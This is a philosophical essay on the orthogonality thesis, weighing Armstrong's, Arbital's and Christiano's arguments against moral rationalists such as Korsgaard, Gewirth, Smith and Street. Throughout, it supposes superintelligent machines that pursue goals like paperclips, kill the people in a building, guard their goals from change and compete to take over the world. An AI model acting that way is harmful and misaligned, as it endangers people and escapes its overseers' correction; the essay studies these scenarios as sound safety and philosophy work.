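Armstrong distinguishes two ways his thesis about superintelligence could be false. According to the incompleteness thesis, no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. According to the stronger convergence thesis, the range of goals such superintelligences could have is smaller than the present range of human motivations. Incompleteness alone would refute him, but he thinks people usually have convergence in mind.

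He suspects that convergence sounds plausible because of how people word it. We might readily agree that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but it seems ridiculous to say that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would perform the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

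Armstrong's main argument is about the designers. Suppose someone has goal G and can build a superintelligence. She is less likely to achieve G if her machine pursues something else, so if she suspects its goals might drift, she will do everything she can to prevent it. If her goals are immoral, she will program the machine not to care about morality. A machine improving itself has the same reason to protect its goal (Bostrom's goal-content integrity). Convergence requires all these efforts to fail for the vast majority of goals, even though superintelligences with those goals are possible. And if designers do often fail, Armstrong asks why their mistakes would narrow the range of goals, when we would expect bugs and accidents to widen it.

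The designers' efforts prove little by themselves. Inventors have tried very hard to build perpetual motion machines, which are physically impossible. The argument relies on the earlier claim that a superintelligence with goal G is possible, because it would then be odd if nobody could ever build one on purpose. Armstrong admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some types of goal are possible in theory but out of our reach. For example, we might only be able to train machines to care about things that they or their trainers can observe.

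Another commenter under Armstrong's draft described how convergence could be true. Getting past some level of intelligence might require "philosophical ability", meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise, and this ability might also lead any agent to decide that a certain goal is the right one. All agents beyond that level would then have the same goal. Armstrong replied that we know too little about philosophy to rule this out or to call it likely. He added that philosophers have made progress on how to pursue a given goal, but apparently none on how to have better goals. He still accepted the argument as a small piece of evidence for convergence.

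A different objection is that most goals might be unstable rather than impossible. On this view, if a machine's values could drift even slightly, they would move towards the right ones, and only people who set out to build an immoral machine would get one. The argument about designers doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns people who are trying to keep the machine's goal fixed. But anyone who holds this view still has to explain why values would drift in a good direction.

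The Effective Altruism Forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong rebuts only an extreme position. All the claims he says his critics must make could be false, and superintelligences might still tend strongly to have similar motives, as humans do. The post also points out an ambiguity in his weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but readers could easily take him to mean that all goals are about equally likely. These criticisms seem fair, because the Oracle argument doesn't show how many of the machines people actually build will have a goal like making paperclips.

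### Is it one agent?

By Armstrong's definition, the Oracle and the module together have a goal, though we might doubt that they form a single agent. If I ask a brilliant lawyer how to keep my neighbour's lawnmower, the lawyer and I don't become one agent. But the combined machine finds a route to more paperclips wherever we start it and whatever we put in its way, and that is all that matters for predicting what it will do.

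A system that combines an Oracle with a module that acts may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a mind could understand a moral argument and remain unmoved. The Oracle understands the argument but doesn't act, and the module acts but has only human-level understanding, so a critic can say that neither is such a mind. The best answer is to integrate them more closely, by giving them one memory and letting the module use everything the Oracle knows, until the two are no more separate than the parts of a brain. It would then be hard to say why the whole didn't count as one agent, although a moral rationalist could still ask whether that agent was rational.

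Some theories of agency separate prediction from choice less sharply. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the usual picture, in which an agent has a model of the world and a utility function, with one from theoretical neuroscience, in which the agent is an "active predictor" and its goal is a probability distribution. An agent that wants paperclips has a distribution that makes a world full of them probable, and it acts to make what happens less surprising under that distribution. The goal distribution is still separate from the model of the world in this theory, so someone could apparently replace it with one that favours saved lives.

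### Does prediction need values?

The Oracle design also assumes that a system can predict extremely well without having goals that interfere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building a predictor of roughly this kind, called Scientist AI. It would form theories about the causes of what it observes and use them to work out the probabilities of answers to questions, without trying to change the world. Scientist AI is meant to be safe, but the paper acknowledges that someone could deliberately modify it to make it an agent, and Armstrong's construction is a modification of that sort.

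But a predictor can't think about everything, so it needs some way to decide what is worth thinking about. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that values provide one. Living things notice what bears on their survival and ignore the rest, so their values work as "relevance filters". He thinks that a system with a value-neutral model of the world and a separate utility function would face a hopeless search. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences. The search would be far larger in the real world, where a paperclip maximiser that tried to list every obstacle would have to include termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

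Heylighen is right that nobody can plan by examining every possibility. But this applies equally to a machine that wants to save lives, and machines can overcome the problem without humanlike values. Chess programs aim only to win, yet they beat every human player because they are good at telling which moves deserve attention. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually work for only one type of problem, and that a general planner needs values that can judge each step as it comes. That may be true, but which steps are relevant still depends on the goal, and a machine could learn which steps tend to lead to paperclips just as it could learn which tend to lead to healthy children. To defend the moral optimist, Heylighen would have to show that only decent values make good filters. His own account of survival suggests otherwise, since parasites presumably have filters that serve them very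 well.

Some evidence also suggests that capable agents contain a predictor that other goals could use. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of simple goals, with performance within a set margin of the best possible, must have learned a model of its environment. Someone could extract the model knowing only how the agent behaves when given each goal. The better the agent performs, the more accurate the model has to be. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it assumes an agent that can already pursue many goals, so it doesn't show that every intelligent machine contains such a model. But it supports Armstrong's suspicion that it would be hard to reserve a very general planner's abilities for one purpose.

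### The cost of separation

Even if separating prediction from goals is possible, it may be inefficient. The LessWrong post *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a fully separated system as having a world model, a planner and a reward function, any of which an engineer could replace without changing the others. Such a system has to plan from scratch before each action. If it looks five steps ahead with 10 options at each step, it must consider 100,000 sequences. Many AI systems instead learn directly which action to take in each situation. This takes much less computation, but what they learn suits one reward and may be useless for another.

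A system that must be ready for any goal has to store information that its present goal will never require. A commuter who has walked the same way to work for years doesn't need a map and hardly has to think, but her habit won't help if her office moves across town. With a map she could go anywhere, but she would have to carry it and keep reading it.

The post distinguishes building a system with any goal from switching a running system from one goal to another, and limits its argument to switching. Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis is about building. They seem to be right, which makes the post's objection to Armstrong much weaker. The Oracle is a system for switching goals, so it would take a lot of resources to run. But a machine that only ever wanted paperclips could form efficient habits of making them, as the commuter does with her route. The Oracle needs the extra resources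 to stay able to switch goals, and a machine devoted to saving lives would need just as many to do the same.

### The strong form

Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Under the weak form, some possible agent has the goal of making paperclips and pursues it effectively, because someone could work out how to achieve that goal. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, or have any odd blind spot about itself. Under the strong form, the only difficulty in being such an agent is finding actions that lead to paperclips.

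Arbital supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we wouldn't forget to grow food in the meantime. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as we would be if we were paid. Some goals are difficult for any agent, such as putting a number of apples on a table that is both even and odd, which we couldn't do for any payment.

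The strong form is more than a definition, because it could be false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if something stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and this defect also made it worse at science. The paid agent would not have the defect, so it would make more paperclips. Arbital says explicitly that it would also count against the thesis if an agent could easily keep a goal of being nice to everyone while rewriting its own code, but had great trouble keeping any other goal.

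Another question on the page is whether the same reasoning would show that a mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 and work just as well. The size of mind design space supports that conclusion as much as it supports the claim that a mind could have any goal, but the argument from tractability supports the claim about goals more strongly. We know of simple designs for effective agents that work with whatever goal they are given, but of none that work with whatever sum they are given for two and two. A paperclip-making machine that got its sums wrong would also make fewer paperclips. The argument from tractability is much better than the one from the size of mind design space, because it gives a reason why goals might vary more freely than beliefs.

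Those simple designs mostly ignore the possibility that an agent will examine and rewrite itself, and a critic could say that doing so would persuade it to change its goal. Arbital's reply relies on research into tiling agents, which build successors or new versions of themselves that keep the same goal. (The name compares a line of such successors to repeating tiles.) By early 2017, researchers had specified agents that could reason about themselves, would choose to keep their preferences, and could handle uncertainty about calculations they hadn't finished. In every specification, the designer could choose the utility function freely.

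These agents are impractically slow, because their computing time is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reason about. If a statement of size $n$ took $2^{2^n}$ steps, size 5 would need about four billion steps and size 10 about $10^{308}$. Arbital argues that anyone who expects all AIs to come to value every sentient being must claim that researchers could make this procedure efficient for an agent that protects such beings, but not for one that makes paperclips. That would be a strange coincidence, but a critic doesn't have to accept that practical machines will be faster versions of this procedure.

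Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in the comments on Arbital. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and that this argument has no bearing on efficiency. Yudkowsky had put the probability of the thesis at 99%. Christiano considered that far too high even if the thesis required the paperclip maximiser to be only half as efficient as its rivals, though he would still have called that version "very likely".

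A small loss of efficiency might not matter much. Christiano imagined two projects competing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. If luck typically changed productivity by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. He worried more that people might say an approach was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001% as effective.

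Christiano's examples of how the strong form could fail give moral optimists little comfort. Perhaps agents that want only to spread their own influence have an advantage, because other agents must constantly suppress self-serving internal processes. Or perhaps an agent's goal has to shape its behaviour at every level, so complicated goals would take more resources to pursue than simple ones. Human values are far more complicated than a desire for paperclips. He therefore thought that if there were goals a powerful agent couldn't efficiently have, ours were much more likely to be among them.

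## What do moral rationalists say reason requires, and would it move every rational mind?

A moral rationalist can accept that engineers could build every machine Armstrong describes, and still say that the machine that kills everyone in the building has a reason to spare them. On this view the machine ignores its reason, as people sometimes ignore theirs. To defend this, a rationalist has to explain how someone can have a reason that doesn't move her, as Christine Korsgaard did, and then show that reason forbids the killing. Alan Gewirth and Michael Smith tried to show that reason makes moral demands on every agent, but philosophers dispute both of their arguments. Even if one of them succeeds, a powerful machine might still not behave well.

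### Reasons that don't move us

David Hume and the twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams both argued that reason alone can't be the foundation of morality, because it can't motivate anyone. On Williams's view, roughly, a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from what he already wants. If the machine wants only paperclips, and no amount of sound deliberation would lead it to want people to live, it has no reason to spare them.

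Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that nobody can establish this from facts about motivation alone. She agrees that a reason must be able to motivate us, but only in so far as we are rational. Coleman, in *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism*, summarises her "internalism requirement" as the view that practical reasons motivate only agents who are appropriately rational. (Unlike motivational internalism, this is a claim about reasons, moral or otherwise, and not about moral judgements.)

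Suppose a woman finds a lump, wants very much to live and knows she should have it examined, but is too frightened to ring the doctor. Her reason to ring hasn't moved her, but nobody would conclude that she has no reason to ring. Even most people who think reason only finds means to our ends would say that fear has made her irrational.

Korsgaard distinguishes two doubts about practical reason. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason can move us, and content scepticism is doubt about whether reason alone requires us to do anything in particular. She argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism. If reason does require the machine not to kill, its indifference shows that it is irrational in that respect, as the woman is. If not, the machine isn't ignoring any reason. Its indifference doesn't show which of these is true.

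This seems right, but it gives rationalists no positive support. Someone who thought that reason required us all to collect stamps could say, just as consistently, that people who don't collect them are irrational. In the woman's case we have other evidence that something has gone wrong, because she wants to live and will probably regret the delay. We have no such evidence about the machine, which gets its paperclips and regrets nothing, so a rationalist needs an independent argument that reason forbids what it did. In 1986 Korsgaard concluded only that *if* pure practical reason has content, Humean arguments can't show that it fails to move rational agents. She later tried to supply that content by deriving it from what it is to be an agent.

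### Gewirth's derivation

Gewirth had already offered an argument of this kind in his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). He claimed that any agent who denies that other agents have rights contradicts herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows when an agent speaks for itself:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
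2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth thinks steps 1 and 2 follow from what it means to act. "Good" in step 2 just means worth achieving, by whatever standard the agent uses. The encyclopedia's example is a burglar, who regards breaking into people's homes as good only in the sense that he wants to do it and so sets out to do it.

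Gewirth defines freedom as controlling one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choices. A man locked in a cellar lacks it, and an addicted man may lack it too. Well-being begins with life, health, food and shelter. It also includes whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as safety from theft and broken promises, and whatever helps those abilities grow, such as education and income. The burglar needs at least some of this to rob anyone, just as a mountaineer needs it to climb.

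Gewirth argues that the burglar, thinking as an agent, must *claim* a right to these things. He avoids arguing that the burglar has the right because he needs them, since that would derive an "ought" from an "is", which Hume is supposed to have shown is impossible. Strictly, then, Gewirth concludes only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights. He thinks this is enough for practical purposes, because what a rational agent ought to do is whatever it must logically accept that it ought to do.

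The resulting principle, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. It forbids the burglary. It also requires agents to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, when helping wouldn't mean a comparable loss for the agent.

The first four steps fit the paperclip machine surprisingly well. It thinks paperclips are worth making, and to make them it must keep running and keep control of its arms. Kornai points out that freedom and well-being resemble the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom expect almost any intelligent agent to have. Gewirth makes the stronger claim that no agent can act without freedom and well-being. So a rationalist and a defender of the orthogonality thesis could describe the machine in much the same way up to step 4.

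Step 1 would be false of machines if they never acted voluntarily, but Kornai's standard for voluntary action is low. He thinks any machine meets it if it fits the usual definition of nondeterministic computation, which allows more than one next step at some points. If a machine can't override what its makers built it to do, he regards it as their instrument and holds the makers responsible.

### Needing something and having a right to it

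Step 5 is much harder to accept. Gewirth defends it by arguing that the agent can't consistently deny it, as lecture notes from Pomona College (2021) explain. If the burglar has no right to freedom and well-being, other people may take them from him, so it is permissible for him not to have them. But he has already said that he must have them. Since he can't hold both views, he has to claim the right.

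A burglar can say that he must stay out of prison and also accept, without contradicting himself, that the police may put him there if they catch him. He means that he can't do what he wants from inside a cell. Likewise, a goalkeeper who says that she must keep the ball out accepts that the other team may try to put it in. She would contradict herself only if "I must stop this shot" meant "you ought not to shoot".

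A defender of Gewirth could answer that the goalkeeper is free to walk off the pitch, whereas nobody can stop being an agent and still pursue anything. The burglar does need his freedom more than the goalkeeper needs to save a goal, but it isn't clear how his stronger need gives anyone else a reason to leave him alone.

If we do let the burglar claim a right, Gewirth has a good argument that the burglar must accept that other people have it too. Suppose the burglar says that he has the right only because he is an American. He would then have to admit that he'd have no such right if he were Canadian, although he would need his freedom just as much. He must therefore have the right because he is an agent, and other people are agents too. A superintelligence couldn't claim the right on account of its intelligence either, since it would need to keep running even if it were stupid.

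However, what this argument yields depends on what the burglar claimed in the first place. Let $F_x$ stand for agent $x$'s having freedom and well-being, and let $R(y, F_x)$ mean that agent $y$ has a reason to protect them. Extending the burglar's claim to all agents could give us either of two results:

$$\forall x\; R(x, F_x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \forall x\,\forall y\; R(y, F_x).$$

Under the formula on the left, each agent has a reason to protect its own freedom and well-being. The killing machine can accept this and agree that the people in the building have every reason to fight back. Under the formula on the right, every agent has a reason to protect everyone's freedom and well-being, so the machine would have a reason not to kill them. But to reach that formula, the burglar would have to start by claiming that *other people* have a reason to protect his freedom, and his need for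 freedom commits him only to claiming that he has such a reason himself.

A related critique, which borrows Gewirth's title *Reason and Morality*, argues that his generalising step depends on a controversial view of reasons for action, and that on a rival view nobody could show, without begging the question, that reason requires every agent to take up a moral perspective. Even *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012), which applies his principle, acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about his claim that agents contradict themselves by rejecting it. The objection seems to defeat the derivation as it stands, although a rationalist might find another way to defend the formula on the right.

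### A computer check and a safety guarantee

Kornai hoped to replace this kind of dispute with a proof that a computer could check, and logicians have since produced one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They had to combine several logics because the argument is about what must be so, what ought to be so and what "I" am committed to. For the last, they adapted the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. In this logic a sentence is valid if it is true whoever says it, as "I am the one speaking" is. Gewirth's steps have to be valid in the same way, for any agent who goes through them.

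Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found and fixed some minor problems in the argument and reconstructed the rest as logically valid. They say they weren't trying to defend Gewirth's theory against its rivals. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from premises and definitions, but not that the premises are true. If one premise is that others ought not to take from an agent what it needs to act, step 5 will pass the check, and the critics will reject the premise instead.

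In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) report that the formalisation Kornai called for now exists, though they describe much of their own work as a research plan. They would rather rely on an AI's rationality than on values people have given it. They argue that people disagree about values and that an AI's alignment with human values may fade as it develops, whereas its rationality can only increase, because more rational rivals would otherwise outcompete it.

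This makes people safer only if the AI acts on what it can prove. In his earlier paper, Kornai claimed that Gewirth's argument, if it contains no errors, would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AI clever enough to follow it. He didn't think a proof alone would be enough, since an AI might refuse to be rational or deceive itself, as people do when they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. His speculative solution was competition between AIs. He hoped for a theorem that no system of deduction could prove more than its rivals without also proving Gewirth's principle. AIs that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage and would restrain those that didn't.

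Even if someone proved such a theorem, the advantage would belong to AIs that can derive the principle, and they might not obey it. A machine could derive it and use the same logical skill to plan a massacre. Kornai defines convincing another agent as getting it to accept a position and act on it. By that definition, a machine may prove the principle without being convinced of it.

Kornai and colleagues come close to this difficulty when they discuss what they call Hume's problem. They picture an AI in which one part makes deductions and another is designed to maximise some quantity, and they ask which should control the other. Ethical behaviour, they write, may require a principle such as Gewirth's to override the AI's "passions". They propose to test different designs in a sandbox where the AI can only prove theorems. The experiments might be useful, but they suggest that the safety would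 come from the engineers who put the deductive part in charge. Other engineers could build the same two parts and put the maximising part in charge.

Kornai also worried that an AI might follow the principle but still not count us as agents. People use earthworms as bait without thinking they are violating anyone's rights, and throughout history they have denied rights to their enemies by calling them subhuman. He considered giving AIs a built-in ability to recognise agents, or proving that any agent ought to equip itself with one, but he had no such proof.

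Another way to connect reason with good behaviour is to make ethics part of what it means to act. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that every truly free action is ethical, and that anything else is mere behaviour. It requires an agent's reasons to be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has the same reasons does the same thing. Someone who jumps a queue to get in sooner fails this test, because if everyone who wanted to get in sooner jumped the queue, he would gain nothing by it. If the killing machine also fails the test, it isn't truly autonomous by this definition, even if it runs for years without human control, but it is just as dangerous to the people in the building.

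### Smith's convergence claim

Smith starts from desires instead of rights. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argues that what someone has a reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Full rationality, he thinks, requires having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating correctly. So a man about to eat a poisonous mushroom he believes is safe has no reason to eat it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew it was poisonous.

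Correct deliberation can change what people want for its own sake, because it includes making their desires more coherent. For example, someone might care about hunger on her own street and in a distant country, but not in the next town. On reflection, she might come to care about hunger wherever it occurs, because a general concern makes better sense of her desires than a concern for particular places. Smith compares this to how we revise particular beliefs and general principles until they fit together.

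He then claims that all fully rational agents would come to want the same things done in any given circumstances, and that these include whatever morality requires of us. "All" has to include every possible rational creature. So the paperclip machine has a reason to spare the people in the building only if it would want to spare them when fully rational.

The evidence for convergence is weak. Smith points to the moral agreement people have reached by arguing, for example about slavery, and suggests they might settle their remaining disagreements the same way. But everyone in these arguments is human. If all human minds lie in a tiny dot within the space of possible minds, as Yudkowsky says, we would expect people to reach considerable agreement whether or not reason would lead every possible mind to the same moral conclusions.

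Smith claims that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, so a single possible agent that was fully rational and wanted something different would refute the claim. His account makes moral requirements depend on this convergence. Without it, there are no moral requirements as he understands them, for people or for machines. His view is therefore much more vulnerable to the argument from possible minds than a realism on which killing is wrong whatever rational agents would want.

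Smith requires more of a rational agent than good planning, so describing a machine that plans brilliantly to make paperclips isn't enough to refute him. But the machine's desires aren't obviously incoherent. It has only one final goal, so it has no scattered concerns to bring together, and more true beliefs would help it make more paperclips. To call the machine irrational, Smith would need a standard by which some perfectly coherent desires are irrational, and he would have to defend that standard without assuming that every agent ought to care about people.

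### Would moral knowledge move a superintelligence?

The argument that Häggström examined doesn't require anyone to be fully rational in Smith's sense. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) considered moral realism as one of four possible problems for the theory that intelligence and final goals are independent. He judged the criticisms he discussed "far from conclusive". In Dung's reconstruction, the argument combines moral realism with the denial of moral scepticism, so that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and with a strong form of internalism, on which, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.

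In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, slightly more metaethicists favoured externalism (44.80%) than internalism (41.18%), and 16.74% gave some other answer. Since 65.35% favoured realism, between 6.5% and 41.2% favoured both realism and internalism, if the same people answered both questions. The survey had no question about scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates.

Many internalists reject the strong version and accept only *conditional internalism*, on which sincere moral judgements motivate people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Suppose a severely depressed man sincerely judges that he ought to visit his mother in hospital, but feels no pull to go. A strong internalist must say that the judgement wasn't sincere or that he felt some pull after all, while a conditional internalist can say that he meant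 it and that his depression blocked the usual motivation. A superintelligence might also fail to meet the condition. It wouldn't have a normal human psychology, and we can't tell whether it would be practically rational until we know what practical rationality requires.

Dung's main objection applies even to strong internalism, because that too is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Even if a judgement must motivate to count as moral, calling it moral doesn't make it motivate anyone, just as calling a woman a widow doesn't make it true that her spouse has died.

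His example is an amoralist professor of moral philosophy. She writes excellent papers about our obligations and gives excellent advice, but doesn't care about any of it. Some strong internalists would say that when she calls an act obligatory, she uses the word in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call obligatory. That wouldn't make her unintelligent, and a superintelligence could be like her.

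The superintelligence was supposed to know the moral truths, which requires judging them to be true. This requirement makes it harder to defend the claim that a superintelligence would have such knowledge. If strong internalism is true, knowing that killing is wrong takes some motivation as well as information and skill in reasoning. A superintelligence has the information and the skill, but whether it has the motivation is what the argument was meant to establish. We therefore can't assume that it knows the moral truths just because it is extremely intelligent.

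A better reply would be that lacking the motivation also makes an agent less able. Someone who has never found anything funny may be bad at guessing which jokes will make an audience laugh. If morality is similar, an indifferent machine would make mistakes about it that a caring machine would avoid. Dung agrees that critics of the orthogonality thesis need this kind of claim. They have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without having certain final goals. His example of the professor suggests that people can become very good at ethics without caring about it, but she is imagined, so the example doesn't prove that they can.

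### From a requirement to a prediction

To predict how a powerful machine would behave, each of these rationalists would need to add a claim about the machine. Korsgaard would have to show that pure reason forbids killing and that the machine is rational in the sense her argument requires. Skill at planning doesn't establish that the machine is rational in this sense, and Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might lack some other faculty needed for full rationality.

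Gewirth would need to repair step 5. Kornai would then need a machine that recognises people as agents and gives up any plan that conflicts with a principle it must accept. The machine would have to put consistency above its other goals, but one whose only goal was to make paperclips would tolerate inconsistency whenever that led to more of them.

Smith would need convergence to be true and some reason to expect real machines to approach full rationality before they did anything irreversible. A machine that would come to care about people after long reflection might kill them before it had finished reflecting.

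The argument from moral knowledge works only if the machine's moral competence motivates it, and does so more strongly than its desire for more paperclips.

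## Do the constructed minds beg the question against rationalism?

Someone who uses the killing machine to refute moral rationalism needs an inference like this:

1. Some possible system understands a moral argument and is unmoved by it.
2. That system is fully rational.
3. So the argument does not bind every rational mind.

An argument "binds" a mind here if the mind would be irrational not to accept it and act on it. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The constructions of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Armstrong support step 1, which a rationalist can accept. She denies step 2 because she thinks a mind that ignores a sound moral argument is irrational in that respect, however good it is at everything else. If we support step 2 only by saying that the constructed mind reasons well about everything except morality, we beg the question, because we assume that full rationality doesn't include responding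 to moral arguments, which is what the rationalist disputes.

This objection applies more to how people use the constructions than to the writers who devised them. Bostrom allows that his superintelligence might not be fully rational, and Armstrong deliberately sets moral realism aside. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about minds in general, not specifically rational ones.

A prediction about machines doesn't depend on step 2. Similarly, a bank deciding how thick to make its vault door needs to know whether someone might try to break in and how skilled they might be, but not whether robbery is irrational. To conclude that a powerful machine could understand the best argument against killing and still kill everyone, we need only step 1 and the claim that the unmoved system could also be very capable. The rationalist's charge can therefore defeat step 3 without affecting the prediction.

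### Four constructed minds

The gray man gives almost no support to step 2. Yudkowsky puts him into a mind to stop it from assenting, so the mind ignores the argument by design. If an engineer rigged a calculator to print 57 whenever the answer is 56, nobody would take the result as evidence about seven times eight. A rationalist can say that the gray man is the same kind of damage and shows only that a rational mind can break. But if he blocks only the path from moral conclusions to plans, the mind's other abilities, such as picking locks, will be unimpaired.

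The mind with an odd prior is harder to dismiss, because nobody interferes with it and it follows Bayes's rule. We can give it an odd prior about morality. Suppose it starts out thinking that the odds are a million to one against killing's being wrong, and that each good argument against killing is ten times likelier to exist if killing really is wrong. If the arguments are independent, then after $n$ of them the odds that killing is wrong are

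$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10^{n}.$$

After six arguments the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour. So a prior of this kind only delays the mind's agreement. The mind could stay unconvinced forever if it started by giving the claim probability zero, or by thinking that good arguments against killing are just as likely to exist whether or not killing is wrong. In the second case, each argument would multiply the odds by 1 and leave them unchanged.

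Both starting points are consistent, but that doesn't make them rational. Most of us would call a man irrational for giving zero probability to Belgium's existence and explaining away every map, even if his explanations never contradicted one another. A rationalist can say the same about a mind that rules out morality before it hears any arguments. The odd prior also concerns only what the mind believes. A mind with an ordinary prior could become certain that killing is wrong and still kill, so the prediction doesn't need an odd prior either. Having an odd prior wouldn't make the machine less dangerous, since a strange view about morality needn't affect its practical beliefs, such as how locks work.

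Bostrom's alien optimiser, in which nothing resembles a belief or a desire, may not even satisfy step 1, because it is doubtful that such a system could *understand* a moral argument. It also doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that could be rational or irrational. If so, it is no more a counterexample to a claim about rational minds than a flood that kills everyone in a building. If someone could build an optimiser like this, that would matter a great deal for predicting what machines will do, but it would hardly matter to the philosophical dispute.

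Armstrong's predictor with a goal module is the best candidate for a fully rational mind. Its predictions are accurate, its preferences are consistent, and it always picks the action with the highest expected score. The machine is fully rational if practical rationality is nothing more than that, but a rationalist rejects this instrumental view. She could agree with the engineers about what every line of the program does and still say that the machine is irrational because one line gives a human life a score of zero. More detail about how the machine works would not settle this disagreement, so supporting step 2 requires an argument about what rationality is.

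### Coherent eccentrics

In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Sharon Street discusses ideally coherent eccentrics, imagined agents with bizarre or cruel values who are consistent and make no factual errors. Hopster explains in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017) that, on Street's theory, whether someone has a reason depends on whether the judgement that she has it would survive scrutiny in light of the facts and all her other value judgements.

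People can still be wrong about their reasons by their own standards. Hopster's example is Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. If she cares about endangered species, she is wrong about her reasons even before anyone tells her. She could also make such a mistake by knowing the facts but failing to connect them with her values, or by never imagining that there could be a reason not to order what her parents always ordered.

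The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a Caligula who makes no such mistake. He tortures people for fun but is, by stipulation, perfectly coherent, imaginative and well informed, and his judgement survives any amount of reflection. Street's theory implies that he is right to think he has a reason to torture. It would also imply that the paperclip machine is right about its reasons, which would be a good ground for step 2.

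Gibbard himself denies that Caligula has a reason to torture anyone. Hopster quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman, who finds it plausible that our ordinary thinking about reasons supports Gibbard on this. So the example can't simply serve as evidence for Street's theory, since many people would take it as evidence against the theory.

Street also argues that if moral truths were fully independent of anyone's attitudes, we would have no guarantee that our moral judgements track them. She doesn't use strange minds in this argument, so it doesn't beg the question. But it is an argument against realists. Korsgaard could agree with Street that reasons depend on the agent's own standpoint and then claim that every agent's standpoint, including Caligula's, commits him to morality. To support step 2, Street also needs the premise that a coherent standpoint can lack that commitment.

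### Tuesdays again

In defending Parfit's Tuesday man, Street tries to make one such standpoint seem less crazy. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she distinguishes two versions of him. In the first, as in Parfit's telling, he minds the pain once Tuesday comes, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week.

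In the second version, he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesdays either. He feels it, but with something like the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Street thinks that when we picture this man in detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

The post objects that she has changed Parfit's example, which was supposed to be about somebody who cares what day it is, not somebody whose feelings change once a week. If the man is calm on Tuesdays, pain on a Tuesday isn't as bad for him, and he has an ordinary preference for having his pains when they won't make him suffer. Even without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded being in pain.

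To separate the two, the post describes a choice for the man. A machine could make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after convincing him that it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself, or it could make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said he was. This is a good objection, and it suggests that Street's eccentric looked reasonable only because his preferences were much like ours.

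Parfit thought that responding to reasons takes more than having coherent preferences. He held that what agony is like gives anyone a reason to avoid it, whatever day it falls on and whatever he wants, and that a man who doesn't respond to that reason has gone wrong even if his preferences are coherent. A rationalist who agrees can say that the machine has coherent preferences but fails to respond to what being killed would mean for the people in the building.

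The machine is very different from the Tuesday man, though. He cares about his own pain on the other six days of the week, so we can call his indifference arbitrary by comparison. The machine has no general concern for people to which it is making an exception. A better comparison would be a man who doesn't care about *any* of his future pain. If we think he is missing something too, inconsistency can't be the explanation, and Parfit's view looks better. But the pain this man ignores is still his own, so someone could accept that we all have a reason to avoid our own agony and deny that the machine has a reason to care about ours.

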